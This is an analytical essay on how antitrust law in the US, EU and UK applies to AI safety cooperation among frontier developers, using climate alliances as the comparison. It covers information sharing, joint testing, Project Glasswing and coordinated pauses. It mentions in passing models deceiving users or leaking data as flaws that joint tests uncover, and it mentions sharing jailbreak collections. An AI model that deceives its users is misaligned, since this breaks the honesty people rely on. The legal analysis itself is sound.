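# What climate agreements between competitors imply for AI safety cooperation

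## Which rules govern climate and AI safety agreements between competitors?

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, limits what rival companies may agree with one another. It is best known for banning price-fixing cartels, but it also covers agreements with a public purpose. For decades competing firms have made joint commitments to cut greenhouse gas emissions, often through climate alliances, which are groups of firms, many of them banks or investors, that pledge to cut emissions or align their business with a climate goal. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now face a similar legal problem, because they compete but some of them also want to cooperate to reduce the risks from their models. An AI safety agreement can range from a shared list of known attacks to a coordinated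 pause, in which several developers stop or slow specified work under the same conditions.

Stan (2026) reported in September, in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, that four consumers allege in court that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI down. Climate agreements are the obvious comparison because they also involve rivals promising restraint largely to benefit people who are not their customers. The value of the comparison depends first on the legal tests, which are the same for both kinds of agreement.

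### Why a good aim is not enough

A customer who dislikes one firm's price or product can go to another. Rivals who agree on what to sell, or how much of it, take that option away. In the standard cartel, the members cut supply, the price rises and each earns more, provided that they trust one another not to secretly sell extra. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) therefore looks for signs in any collaboration that competitors no longer act independently or that they gain market power by acting together.

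Neither sign depends on motive. Buyers pay the higher price even if the sellers meant well, and regulators can't reliably tell sincere concern from an excuse. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety". Even with good motives, a handful of firms should not be steering national energy policy. Hanawalt and Fitch mostly criticize the legal attack on climate alliances in *Guilt by (Climate) Association* (2026), but they grant that an alliance of most of the world's largest asset managers looks like unaccountable private government. The same could be said of a handful of AI companies that settle among themselves how fast the technology should advance.

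The leading American case on whether good intentions can justify restricting competition is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence. *Climate and Antitrust* (Veno, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) summarises the holding as saying that a defendant cannot rely on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable, even where cost cutting could endanger consumers. In 1990 the Court also rejected the defence of trial lawyers who had organised a boycott and cited poor defendants' right to effective counsel.

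Under this holding, companies can still argue that joint safety work gives customers a better product, because quality is one of the things rivals compete on, but they cannot argue that customers would be better off with less competition. Two developers who test each other's models for dangerous flaws can make the quality argument. If they agreed to hold models back because racing is dangerous, their argument would be much closer to the engineers'.

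### The American tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court long ago limited this to unreasonable restraints, according to an FTC guide to the antitrust laws. Read literally, the section would ban two people from forming a partnership. It covers only agreements, so a company that decides alone to withhold a product does not breach it. A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual, according to the text in OpenJurist's *15 USC 1*. Private plaintiffs can also sue, normally for three times their losses.

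Courts judge agreements under one of two tests. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain kinds of agreement without examining their effects or the reasons for them. The rule covers price fixing, bid rigging, market division and some group boycotts, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone. It also covers output restrictions, which are agreements between competitors to produce, develop or sell less than they would if competing. Once a plaintiff has proved such an agreement and a resulting injury, the defendants' justifications are irrelevant. However, the Supreme Court has warned judges against applying the rule to new kinds of arrangement that they have little experience with. Veno and colleagues expect this caution to keep courts from applying it to most climate agreements, and an AI developer's lawyer would surely cite the same warning.

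Courts judge all other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The burden of proof shifts between the two sides. Suppose three developers agree not to release any model that fails a shared test for help with biological weapons. A customer who sues must first show substantial harm to competition, such as a long delay to products that people would have bought. The developers must then give a procompetitive reason, perhaps that businesses buy more AI when they trust it. If they do, the customer can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have worked as well, such as sharing the test results and letting each developer decide alone. On a strict reading of the engineers' case, the court does not weigh bystanders' lives against lost sales at any step. Another of the Chamber's experts took roughly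 that view, arguing that agencies and courts lack both the authority and the expertise to offset competitive harm with benefits of a different kind.

Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff usually also has to prove market power, the ability to raise prices above the competitive level in a defined market. Courts have usually looked for at least half the market in monopolisation cases and often accept a smaller share under section 1. Veno and colleagues see this requirement as a serious obstacle to suits against climate agreements, whose signatories come from many industries. It would protect frontier AI developers less, because they are few and sell similar products to largely the same customers.

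There is little official guidance on this at present. In 2000 the Department of Justice and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which explained how the agencies would apply the two tests, but they withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what a replacement should cover, and their suggested topics included information and data sharing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way in July. A company that wants an answer sooner can ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge conduct the company proposes.

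### The European test

The European rule is Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020). Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A coordinated pause in AI development would clearly count as limiting technical development, and a joint refusal to finance coal mines would count as limiting investment.

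Where American courts put most of the balancing inside the question of whether a restraint is unreasonable, the treaty has a separate exemption, Article 101(3). A restrictive agreement escapes the prohibition if it meets four conditions, all of them at once:

1. It brings a real gain: goods are made or distributed better, or the agreement advances "technical or economic progress".
2. It allows consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
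3. It imposes no restrictions that are not indispensable to those aims.
4. It does not give the companies the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

An agreement that fails is automatically void.

The list of acceptable benefits is wider than the American one, since "technical or economic progress" can cover more than competition. The requirement that consumers receive a fair share is harder to apply, because cleaner air and a lower risk of an AI-assisted attack also benefit people who never buy the product. Lawyers call these out-of-market benefits, and regulators have disagreed about how far they count. A shared database of attacks on AI models restricts very little, so its members could easily show that the restriction is indispensable, as another condition requires. A pause that every leading developer joined would leave hardly any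 competition at the frontier while it lasted, so it would have difficulty meeting the last condition even if the reasons for pausing were excellent.

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) is an early study of how these rules apply to fourteen proposed forms of AI cooperation. Some were meant for a distant future, such as a promise to share windfall profits, or the "Assist Clause" in OpenAI's charter, a commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI and to start helping it. Others were nearer-term, such as exchanging information, monitoring one another and setting standards. Hua and Belfield found a tension with Article 101 but concluded that careful structuring should avoid serious problems. They also stressed the risks for companies that get it wrong. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, private claims can exceed the fine,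 and the rules apply to American and Chinese companies that have customers in the EU. Even a remote risk of these penalties could have a chilling effect, in which firms abandon lawful cooperation because they fear investigation or litigation.

Enforcers treat climate agreements between competitors differently, so the agreements are a more helpful precedent for AI developers in some jurisdictions than in others. Hanawalt and Fitch report that authorities in the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore have, to varying degrees, endorsed some cooperation between competitors for the sake of sustainability, while US enforcers have not. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, told a Senate hearing in 2022 that companies had come to the agency claiming an exemption for environmental and social goals, and that there was "no such thing". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's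 antitrust division at the time, took the same position. The agreements can still be legal without an exemption. Veno and colleagues, three of whom are lawyers who normally represent antitrust plaintiffs, think that most are lawful under the ordinary tests, chiefly because members keep wide discretion over how to meet their goals. Thirteen state attorneys general disagree and have sued three large asset managers in *Texas v. BlackRock*.

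### From shared data to stopped work

Climate agreements and AI safety agreements each cover a range of conduct, and the legal risk varies more within each range than between the two. The table lists agreements from mildest to most restrictive. Its AI column draws partly on the forms of cooperation set out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), which surveys the US side of the question.

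| Climate agreement | AI safety agreement | Main worry for competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared disclosure:** firms publish their emissions in a common format | **Incident and threat sharing:** developers tell each other about failures, near misses and attacks | Rivals learn one another's commercial plans |
| **Common standards:** firms measure emissions, or grade climate plans, by the same method | **Joint testing:** developers examine each other's models or run the same tests | A method can favour some firms; testers may see unreleased products |
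| **Emissions pledges:** each firm commits to a target and chooses its own means | **Common standards:** developers adopt the same minimum safeguards | Members stop competing on something; outsiders may be unable to comply |
| **Financing limits:** banks or investors agree not to fund certain projects | **Release conditions:** developers agree not to release a model until it meets set criteria | A group boycott, or a joint delay of products |
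| **Plant closures:** producers agree to shut down capacity | **Coordinated pause:** developers agree to stop or slow specified work | An output restriction, with a risk of per se condemnation |

The climate and AI agreements correspond only roughly. Common standards appear lower in the AI column because a shared way of measuring emissions doesn't change a firm's product, while a shared safeguard changes what an AI model will do for its user.

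The wording of an agreement can also move it up or down a row. Members of the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, an alliance of investment firms, signed up to a document that mentions an immediate end to building new coal infrastructure. Taken alone, that looks like a financing limit or worse, but Hanawalt and Fitch point out that it was one of five options. Another was a phase-out of coal investments with no set date, which makes the document read more like an ordinary pledge. AI agreements will lead to the same disputes. The meaning of "We will not release a model that fails this test" depends on whether each developer runs the test and draws its own conclusion, or a rival's test result obliges everybody to stop.

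A court would most likely apply the rule of reason to agreements in the upper rows, and well-drafted ones should survive it. The legal risk is serious at the bottom of the table. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) calls a coordinated pause possibly the most useful safety measure available, but warns that a court could readily treat it as an output restriction. Legal caution may already be affecting milder forms of cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, but this is a guess, and both companies also had commercial reasons not to share unreleased models.

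### Two AI arrangements in practice

The clearest example of the mildest kind of agreement comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that frontier developers set up in 2023. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information on three subjects, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The first is vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into models or tamper with them. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or to act autonomously. Sharing is voluntary and open only to members. The Forum worked with members' experts and lawyers for about a year on the agreement's scope and legal protections.

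The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and it credits the system with "ensuring antitrust compliance". Outsiders cannot easily check that because, as Felstead notes, the Forum has published very little about how the sharing works. The legal risk looks small on the published description, which covers no prices, customers or release dates and leaves every member free to build and sell what it likes. Sharing information about capabilities of concern carries the most risk, because a developer that warns its rivals about what an unreleased model can do also tells them something about its next product. Limiting sharing to members is also a risk, because a developer outside the Forum has to find the same weaknesses by itself. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, beginning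 with other frontier AI companies, which would ease this problem. In a later brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for responsible sharing, so its lawyers have evidently not resolved every legal question.

Project Glasswing is harder to classify. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 around Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company decided against a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, JPMorganChase and the security firm CrowdStrike, and mentions more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They received access to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. The partners were to share information and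 best practices with each other as far as they could. By June the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries.

In a 2026 essay for *ProMarket*, a University of Chicago publication, Madhavi Singh argued that the project risks breaching section 1. Dozens of powerful companies exchange technical data privately, and the Justice Department has made clear that exchanging information can be unlawful even without price fixing. Singh also objected to the exclusion of competitors. Google could secure its browser with Mythos while makers of competing browsers could not, and CrowdStrike gained a tool that smaller security firms lacked. If the partners jointly kept outsiders away, a court might see a concerted refusal to deal, which can be illegal per se. Singh also doubts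 the project's premise, noting that OpenAI once held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous and the large-scale harms it feared never came.

The GPT-2 comparison is the weakest part of Singh's argument, given the more than 10,000 serious flaws found in real software. The point about exclusion is better, but Section 1 requires an agreement, and Singh does not show that Anthropic agreed with anyone to keep others out. Anthropic says the choice of whom to admit was its own, and a company is normally within its rights to pick its customers. That would be different if Google or CrowdStrike had a say in excluding their competitors. Most partners, with the clear exception of Google, are more Anthropic's customers than its rivals, so Glasswing is only partly an agreement between competing AI developers. It also became less exclusive in October 2026, when Anthropic moved the members into one tier of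 a wider programme to which security professionals can apply. The early partners still had a head start of months, which can matter in security.

Singh wants the project to continue, but with its members asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. The letter could limit the exchange to security risks, set an end date for exclusive access and bar partners from using the model to improve their commercial products. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department fast-tracked such letters for medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. A letter makes later enforcement much less likely, though still possible.

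## Does slowing AI development restrict output in a way that cutting emissions does not?

A coordinated pause would restrict output much more directly than an emissions pledge does, because competitors would be promising to build less of what they sell, or to improve it more slowly, rather than to pollute less. The best legal defence of climate alliances therefore does little to protect a pause. That defence works better for joint testing and safety standards, which leave developers free to build and sell.

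### The by-product defence

Hanawalt and Fitch wrote their defence in response to *Texas v. BlackRock*, in which the states accuse three asset managers of using climate alliances to cut coal production. A climate pledge, they argue, does not hold back the product that customers want, as a cartel does. Some simple arithmetic shows why:

net emissions = amount produced × emissions per unit − offsets

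An offset is an emissions reduction that a firm pays for elsewhere, for example by funding tree planting. A coal company that buys enough offsets can reach net zero while mining as much coal as before, or even more. Because it can buy offsets almost instantly, competitors learn very little from its net-zero pledge about how much coal it will produce next year, which cartel members need to know to trust one another.

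Other pledges are to cut emissions themselves. For these, Hanawalt and Fitch distinguish a product from a by-product. US courts define a market by what customers treat as interchangeable, and nobody buys greenhouse gases from a coal company. Emissions are an externality, a cost that falls on bystanders. On their view, a firm that emits less is not withholding anything from its customers.

Hanawalt and Fitch rely mainly on *California Dental Association v. FTC*, a 1999 Supreme Court case. About three-quarters of California's dentists belonged to the association, which restricted how they could advertise discounts and the quality of their work. An appeals court had called this a form of output limit because it reduced the supply of information. The Supreme Court found that reasoning "puzzling", since the output that mattered was presumably dental services (opinion on FindLaw). Hanawalt and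 Fitch apply the Supreme Court's reasoning to coal and its emissions.

The case supports them less than they suggest. They say the Court held that the dentists' rules were not an unlawful output reduction, but it held only that the appeals court had condemned the rules too quickly, and it sent the case back for a closer look. The Court added that the rules might still turn out to be anticompetitive, and four justices would have upheld the ruling against the dentists. The Court also asked whether the limit on advertising "obviously tends to limit the total delivery of dental services". A limit on something other than the product can therefore still count as an output restriction if it reduces supply of the product.

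### Does less carbon mean less coal?

The states make that argument in their complaint, asserting that a coal company has "no realistic path" to lower emissions except lower production. In the arithmetic above, they treat emissions per tonne as fixed and ignore offsets. In August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case go ahead and wrote that the managers had committed to goals that "necessarily result in the reduction of coal output".

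That was not a finding of fact. Kernodle was deciding whether to dismiss the case before the evidence was in, and ESG Dive quoted his reminder that at this stage the court "must assume that Plaintiffs' allegations are true". In Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock*, Hanawalt notes that both sides will be gathering evidence through 2027 and that the judge left "weighty economics questions" for later. One is whether coal output fell because the country has been using less coal for years. Another is whether a conspiracy explains why listed coal companies in which the managers held shares cut output while prices rose, whereas privately owned ones increased it. The states rely on that comparison, but Hanawalt replies that listed companies face more pressure over their reputations and have more to disclose, so they might have cut back without conspiring.

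For coal, the states' inference is stronger than Hanawalt and Fitch allow. They object that the states cite no authority for it and ignore technology that reduces emissions from coal plants. They add that attorneys general from twelve of the thirteen states had praised President Trump's promotion of "clean coal". But very few coal plants capture their carbon, and Hanawalt and Fitch concede that climate advocates might agree with the states here. The defence is much stronger in industries that can make the same product with less pollution. An electricity company, for example, can replace coal with wind and sell as much power as before.

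The judge also declined to apply the per se rule and will use the rule of reason instead, because the states allege an agreement among investors to pressure companies in another industry, which he called the first of its kind. Frontier developers could not count on the same treatment, because in a pause they would limit their own products in the market where they compete.

### What a pause holds back

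A pause in AI development limits what models can do, which is what customers pay for. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If that pace would otherwise continue, a six-month pause would deny customers models that could handle tasks almost three times as long. A plaintiff would not need an inference like the one about coal, because the developers would have announced the restriction themselves.

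AI also has no equivalent of the carbon offset, because a developer can't cancel the danger of a model it trains by paying someone else to be careful. Under a pause, every developer would also know when its rivals will not be releasing anything new, whereas competitors learn little about a coal company's production plans from its net-zero pledge.

Frontier developers compete largely by releasing better models, and a pause in training would suspend that competition. Felstead counts limits on development as output restrictions, and EU law explicitly forbids them. Developers could correctly answer that existing models would stay on sale during a pause, so the amount of AI that people use might keep growing. This could reduce the damages in a lawsuit.

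Some dangerous AI capabilities can be by-products, as emissions are. Lawful customers do not pay for a model's ability to help make biological weapons, so an agreement to remove that ability would be quite close to an emissions pledge. The comparison fails for hacking, because Project Glasswing's partners wanted Claude Mythos Preview for the same skill that made it too dangerous for general release. It is also weak for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic had this danger in mind when it raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in 2026. A model would need to be excellent at programming and research to build its successor, and businesses buy models for those same abilities.

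A narrower agreement might avoid this problem. Developers could promise not to let AI systems run AI research by themselves, while human researchers continued to improve the models. This would restrict how the product is made, much as a manufacturer might give up coal power without making fewer goods. Like the states in Texas, a plaintiff would respond that developers have no realistic way to keep improving their models at the same speed without the forbidden method. The more AI accelerates AI research, the more convincing that response becomes.

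### Testing and safety standards

When two developers test each other's models, neither has to give up anything it wants to sell. Each receives the results and decides alone how to respond. Many of the flaws these tests uncover are true by-products that customers don't want, such as a model deceiving them or leaking their data, so fixing them improves the product. Felstead expects most collaboration of this kind to survive under the rule of reason. Congress drew a similar line in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason for contracts on joint research and testing but excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a member's products.

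Shared safeguards are a harder case because they sometimes block legitimate users, as when a filter against biological weapons turns away a vaccine researcher. Under the test in *California Dental*, a court would ask whether the filter obviously tends to reduce the total supply of AI services, and the filter usually would not.

The dentists' case is even more useful for rules about safety claims. The Court took seriously the argument that patients can't judge a dentist's claims about quality, so a rule against unverifiable claims might help competition. Most buyers of AI likewise can't judge a developer's claim that its model is safe. Developers who agreed to publish the results of the same tests in the same format could argue that this would help customers choose better. But they would still have to allow truthful advertising. The dissenting justices were troubled by the FTC's finding that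 the dentists' association had suppressed promises, such as a one-year guarantee on dental work, without checking whether they were true.

### Four ways to organise a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) sets out the most developed design for a pause. The scheme starts by testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research. Other developers are told about the failure and stop their own work on similar models. Researchers then study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place, and work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds.

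Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what obliges the developers to stop. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What obliges developers to stop | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Only public pressure; each developer decides alone | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Pausing agreement** | A contract to commission outside tests, report failures and stop together | High; a court could condemn it per se as an output restriction |
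| **Mutual auditor** | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells the others to stop when one developer's model fails | Easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still halts another firm's work |
| **Pausing requirements** | A law or regulation | None, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Separate contracts with an auditor would do little by themselves to reduce antitrust risk, because courts are familiar with rivals who coordinate through a middleman and call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The auditor helps mainly because no developer gets to decide when a competitor must stop. If the tests are objective and the auditor has no discretion, the scheme is harder to use to hold back a rival, and developers have a better case for being judged under the rule of reason.

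Voluntary pausing may carry more legal risk than it seems to. Felstead points out that courts do not infer an agreement from parallel behaviour alone. But plaintiffs can often find more evidence. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* entry, the judge, assuming the states' allegations were true, inferred a possible agreement partly from the fact that the asset managers had joined a climate initiative at around the same time. He also counted their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as a sign of agreement. If several AI developers declared that AI was becoming dangerous, each said it would stop if the others did, and all of them stopped in the same month, a plaintiff could cite both their parallel conduct and their shared concern about safety, however sincere, as evidence of an agreement. Consumers have already sued over an alleged slowdown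 pact.

### Why a working pause resembles a working cartel

A developer that pauses alone mostly hands the lead to someone else. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technologies that could threaten humanity's survival, called on all developers to halt training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer stopped. Felstead says this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

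Cartels have the same difficulty, and they last only if members can detect cheating and make it costly. The tools that solve this problem for a pause are also useful to a plaintiff:

- A binding commitment settles what each developer has to do, and it is itself the agreement that section 1 requires.
- When a developer notifies the others of a failed test, they know when to stop. The notices are also messages between competitors about their future products.
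- Inspections reassure each developer that its rivals have really stopped, and they show that each was relying on the rest.
- If there are penalties for breaking the pause, nobody can easily claim later that it was only a statement of good intentions.

Felstead regards this as the real difficulty, and careful drafting won't remove it. Climate alliances are easier to defend largely because they require so little. Their members could count offsets and choose among several approaches, and Hanawalt and Fitch see no clear sign that the asset managers ever committed to limiting coal output. An AI pause with terms this loose would be fairly safe in court but probably would not stop anyone from training a model.

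### Would the danger excuse a pause?

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered limits that the main US college sports association had placed on televised football games. It said that agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se because they are very likely to harm competition. The Court ruled against the association, but it judged the television limits under the rule of reason because competitors in a sport have to agree on some things, such as the size of the field and the number of players, to have a product at all.

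Felstead thinks that developers with an independent auditor might be able to use this reasoning. It is a weak argument for a pause, because a football match needs common rules, whereas developers can build and sell AI models without pausing. They would have to argue that unrestrained competition will end in a disaster that leaves no market to compete in, and the engineers' case counts against that argument.

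The U.S. Supreme Court called the engineering society's safety argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act and refused to make an exception for work that affects public safety. It also held that the defence confirmed the anticompetitive purpose of the society's ban on competitive bidding. By arguing that competition was dangerous, the society had admitted that it meant to suppress competition. Developers make the same admission when they say they need a pause because they would otherwise race each other.

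Their best reply is that most of the harm from AI would fall on outsiders. Felstead sees some merit in this, since the risks are catastrophic and widely spread, and most of the people at risk are not party to any sale. An engineer's client who wants a careful design can pay for one, but a company that buys AI has much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers, so competition does not reward developers for providing it. This argument is economically sound but less promising in law. A collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court knew this when it rejected the defence. AI could do far more damage than a bridge, but nothing in the ruling suggests that a greater danger would have changed the outcome.

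The ruling leaves room for narrower agreements. The society's ban applied to all projects, simple or complicated, and to all clients, experienced or naive. The Court said the society could ask to adopt a guideline aimed only at deceptively low bids. A halt to all training above a certain size has the same fault as the original ban, because it would stop harmless projects along with dangerous ones. An agreement that applied only to models that had failed a specific test would be closer to the guideline.

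### The carmakers who agreed not to clean too well

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with their rival Daimler that limited only technical development. The agreement concerned diesel cars that inject AdBlue, a liquid containing urea, into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A car that injects more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. According to the Commission's press release in EACCNY's *Antitrust*, from June 2009 to October 2014 the companies held regular technical meetings at which they agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills. They also shared their estimates of average AdBlue consumption.

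The companies could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required. Instead, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Law Newsletter* (2021), they let each other know that none would aim above the minimum standard. Their offence was that they had stopped competing to do better. The Commission did not find that they had broken the emission rules, and it kept the case separate from the scandal over devices that cheated emission tests.

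The Commission treated the agreement as a restriction "by object", meaning one so harmful by nature that the authority need not prove it affected the market. It relied on the words in Article 101 about limiting technical development. No earlier cartel decision had rested on that ground alone, so the Commission reduced all the companies' fines by 20%. Volkswagen paid about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel, avoiding a fine of about €727 million. An AI developer that grew nervous about a joint pause would have the same incentive to report its partners. All three carmakers admitted taking part and settled, so the case is weaker authority than a contested judgment would be.

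The decision is a serious warning for developers considering an AI pause. They could not escape liability by showing that they had never discussed prices or divided up customers, and they might have to defend the pause even if no one had proved that it caused harm. Unlike the carmakers, they could point to a safety benefit, but they would still have to meet all four conditions of Article 101(3).

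The decision also complicates the by-product defence, in which Hanawalt and Fitch treat emissions as something customers do not buy. The Commission regarded cleaner exhaust as a feature on which carmakers should compete, and said customers had lost some choice. Safety can also be such a feature, and Hua and Belfield call responsible development an essential part of competition between AI companies. If developers agreed not to do more safety testing than one another, they would repeat the carmakers' offence almost exactly.

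### Ceilings and floors

The carmakers agreed to limit their efforts to clean the exhaust, but they also cooperated in ways that the Commission's competition department saw no reason to investigate further. The department listed several of these in a letter published as the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). The companies had jointly written minimum quality requirements for certain parts, and each remained free to demand more. They had standardised the AdBlue filler neck so that any bottle or pump would fit any car. They had also concentrated their joint work on one cleaning technology, but each could still develop others and bring them to market. The letter is the department's view, not a formal decision, but it offers unusually practical guidance on how far technical cooperation can go.

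Most AI safety standards can follow this pattern. Developers could agree on a minimum set of tests for every new model, or on basic protection against theft, as long as each may do more and tell its customers so. The minimum becomes a maximum if they also promise one another, openly or not, that nobody will exceed it. This can happen by accident when engineers from rival companies meet every month to discuss what level of testing is reasonable.

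A pause limits technical development. The treaty prohibits such limits and makes no exception in its wording for development that ought to go slower. A pause would leave developers free to do safety research, and giving them time for it is much of the point. But it could also hold back some safety work, because researchers cannot study the behaviour of a more capable model that nobody has trained. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would add to this problem by stopping developers from publishing research related to the dangerous capability.

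Some pauses are nevertheless closer to a minimum safety requirement than others. Suppose every developer agrees not to release a model until it passes a test of whether it would help someone make biological weapons. A developer whose model fails can release it once the problem is fixed, and a developer whose model passes can carry on. This works like the carmakers' minimum requirements, although a very demanding test could still keep products off the market for a long time. A developer that has to stop because a competitor's model failed is in a different position. It may have met every safety requirement and still be unable to sell, and improving its own model may not end the pause. Alaga and Schuett had a good reason to include this step, since similar models may share the same danger, but legally it turns a safety requirement into a limit on a rival's output.

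## Do climate agreements gain from public targets that AI safety lacks?

An agreement between competitors is easier to defend when someone else has set its goal. Climate alliances can cite national laws that set a date for net zero and the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which nearly every government agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Frontier AI developers have no comparable target. Several laws and pledges require them to manage severe risks, but none specifies how much risk is too much. This difference matters most in Britain, where the competition regulator favours agreements that serve a public climate target. It matters much less in the United States, where climate targets give little legal protection.

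### How a temperature goal reached British supermarkets

In 2023 WWF-UK, a conservation charity, asked Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about a plan for leading supermarkets that together sell about 60% of the country's groceries. Each supermarket would require the suppliers behind at least 80% of its supply-chain emissions to set a net-zero target. Five supermarkets had already promised to cover 50%, but they had not jointly committed to reward or punish suppliers. Under the new plan, suppliers that complied might get better payment terms, and those that refused might lose the supermarket's business. The CMA (2024) replied that it did not expect to take action, although a regulator would normally be concerned about competitors jointly threatening to drop suppliers.

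The Paris goal made the plan much easier to accept. To keep warming to 1.5°C, global emissions have to fall by 45% by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050. The Science Based Targets initiative, a partnership of three environmental organisations and a United Nations body, converts that path into targets for individual companies. In farming it sets targets for single products, with yearly cuts ranging from 2.4% for beef to 3.9% for chicken. The supermarkets therefore did not have to agree among themselves how much a supplier should cut, which is the sort of decision that regulators least want rivals to make together. They also did not have to persuade the CMA that the cuts were worth making, because Parliament had committed the UK in 2019 to net zero by 2050. The target also gave the CMA a quantity to measure, so it could put a rough value on the emissions the plan would save.

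The target did not settle which suppliers to include or how to reward or penalise them. The CMA thought that each supermarket should decide these matters alone, since the plan could work without agreement on either. It also accepted that the supermarkets needed to act together, partly because their earlier separate efforts had had mixed success. Frontier developers could offer the same kind of evidence if they could show that safety commitments made alone had failed under competitive pressure.

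The case is a modest precedent because the CMA made only a light review, did not consult suppliers and reserved the right to look again. Applying the public target to the supermarkets also required a method from a private initiative. That initiative was not entirely independent, since WWF International helped to found it and WWF-UK wanted the supermarkets to use its method. The CMA was satisfied that the method was widely used and generally considered credible. AI safety has no agreed public goal, and does not yet have a method with that standing for turning such a goal into a limit for a particular model.

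### Britain's exception for climate change

British law exempts restrictive agreements on nearly the same four conditions as Article 101(3). Normally, benefits outside the affected market do not count towards consumers' fair share, so the customers who pay more must themselves gain enough to make up for the higher price. The CMA made an exception for climate change in its October 2023 Green Agreements Guidance, which lets the parties count benefits to all UK consumers.

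The CMA's *Draft guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) gives the example of delivery companies that agree to switch to electric vehicles. If deliveries became more expensive, the companies could weigh the higher price against the benefit of lower emissions to the whole country, not just the small part their own customers enjoy. They would still have to meet the other three conditions.

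The hardest condition for an industry-wide pause to meet is that some competition must remain. Dolmans, Holland and colleagues (2023) report in *UK CMA Publishes Green Agreements Guidance* that the final guidance calls for "meaningful" competition but does not treat a temporary loss of competition as an obstacle. The same reasoning could support a short pause with a fixed end date, although the guidance covers only environmental agreements.

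The CMA justified the exception by the size of the threat, the degree of public concern and the binding national and international commitments that successive governments had made. It also worried that the ordinary test would have perverse effects. A company that gives up fossil fuels on its own may lose customers to rivals that don't, so each company waits for the others.

Of these reasons, the binding commitments give companies the best answer to the usual objection to counting benefits for people outside the affected market. The CMA's ordinary test exists partly to stop companies from giving up competition for other public goals and leaving some consumers worse off. When Parliament has set a net-zero date, the companies can reply that elected politicians have already decided the goal is worth paying for.

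Public targets are less prominent in the final guidance than in the draft, which defined a climate change agreement as one that contributes to the UK's binding targets. Mills & Reeve's *Going green* points out that the final definition is looser. But the parties must still show that the benefits meet or exceed binding legal requirements or well-established targets, and Dolmans and colleagues confirm that the Paris goals count. Because of this requirement, a competition lawyer quoted in Travel Weekly's *CMA Guidance on Green Agreements only goes so far* doubted that the exception would change much.

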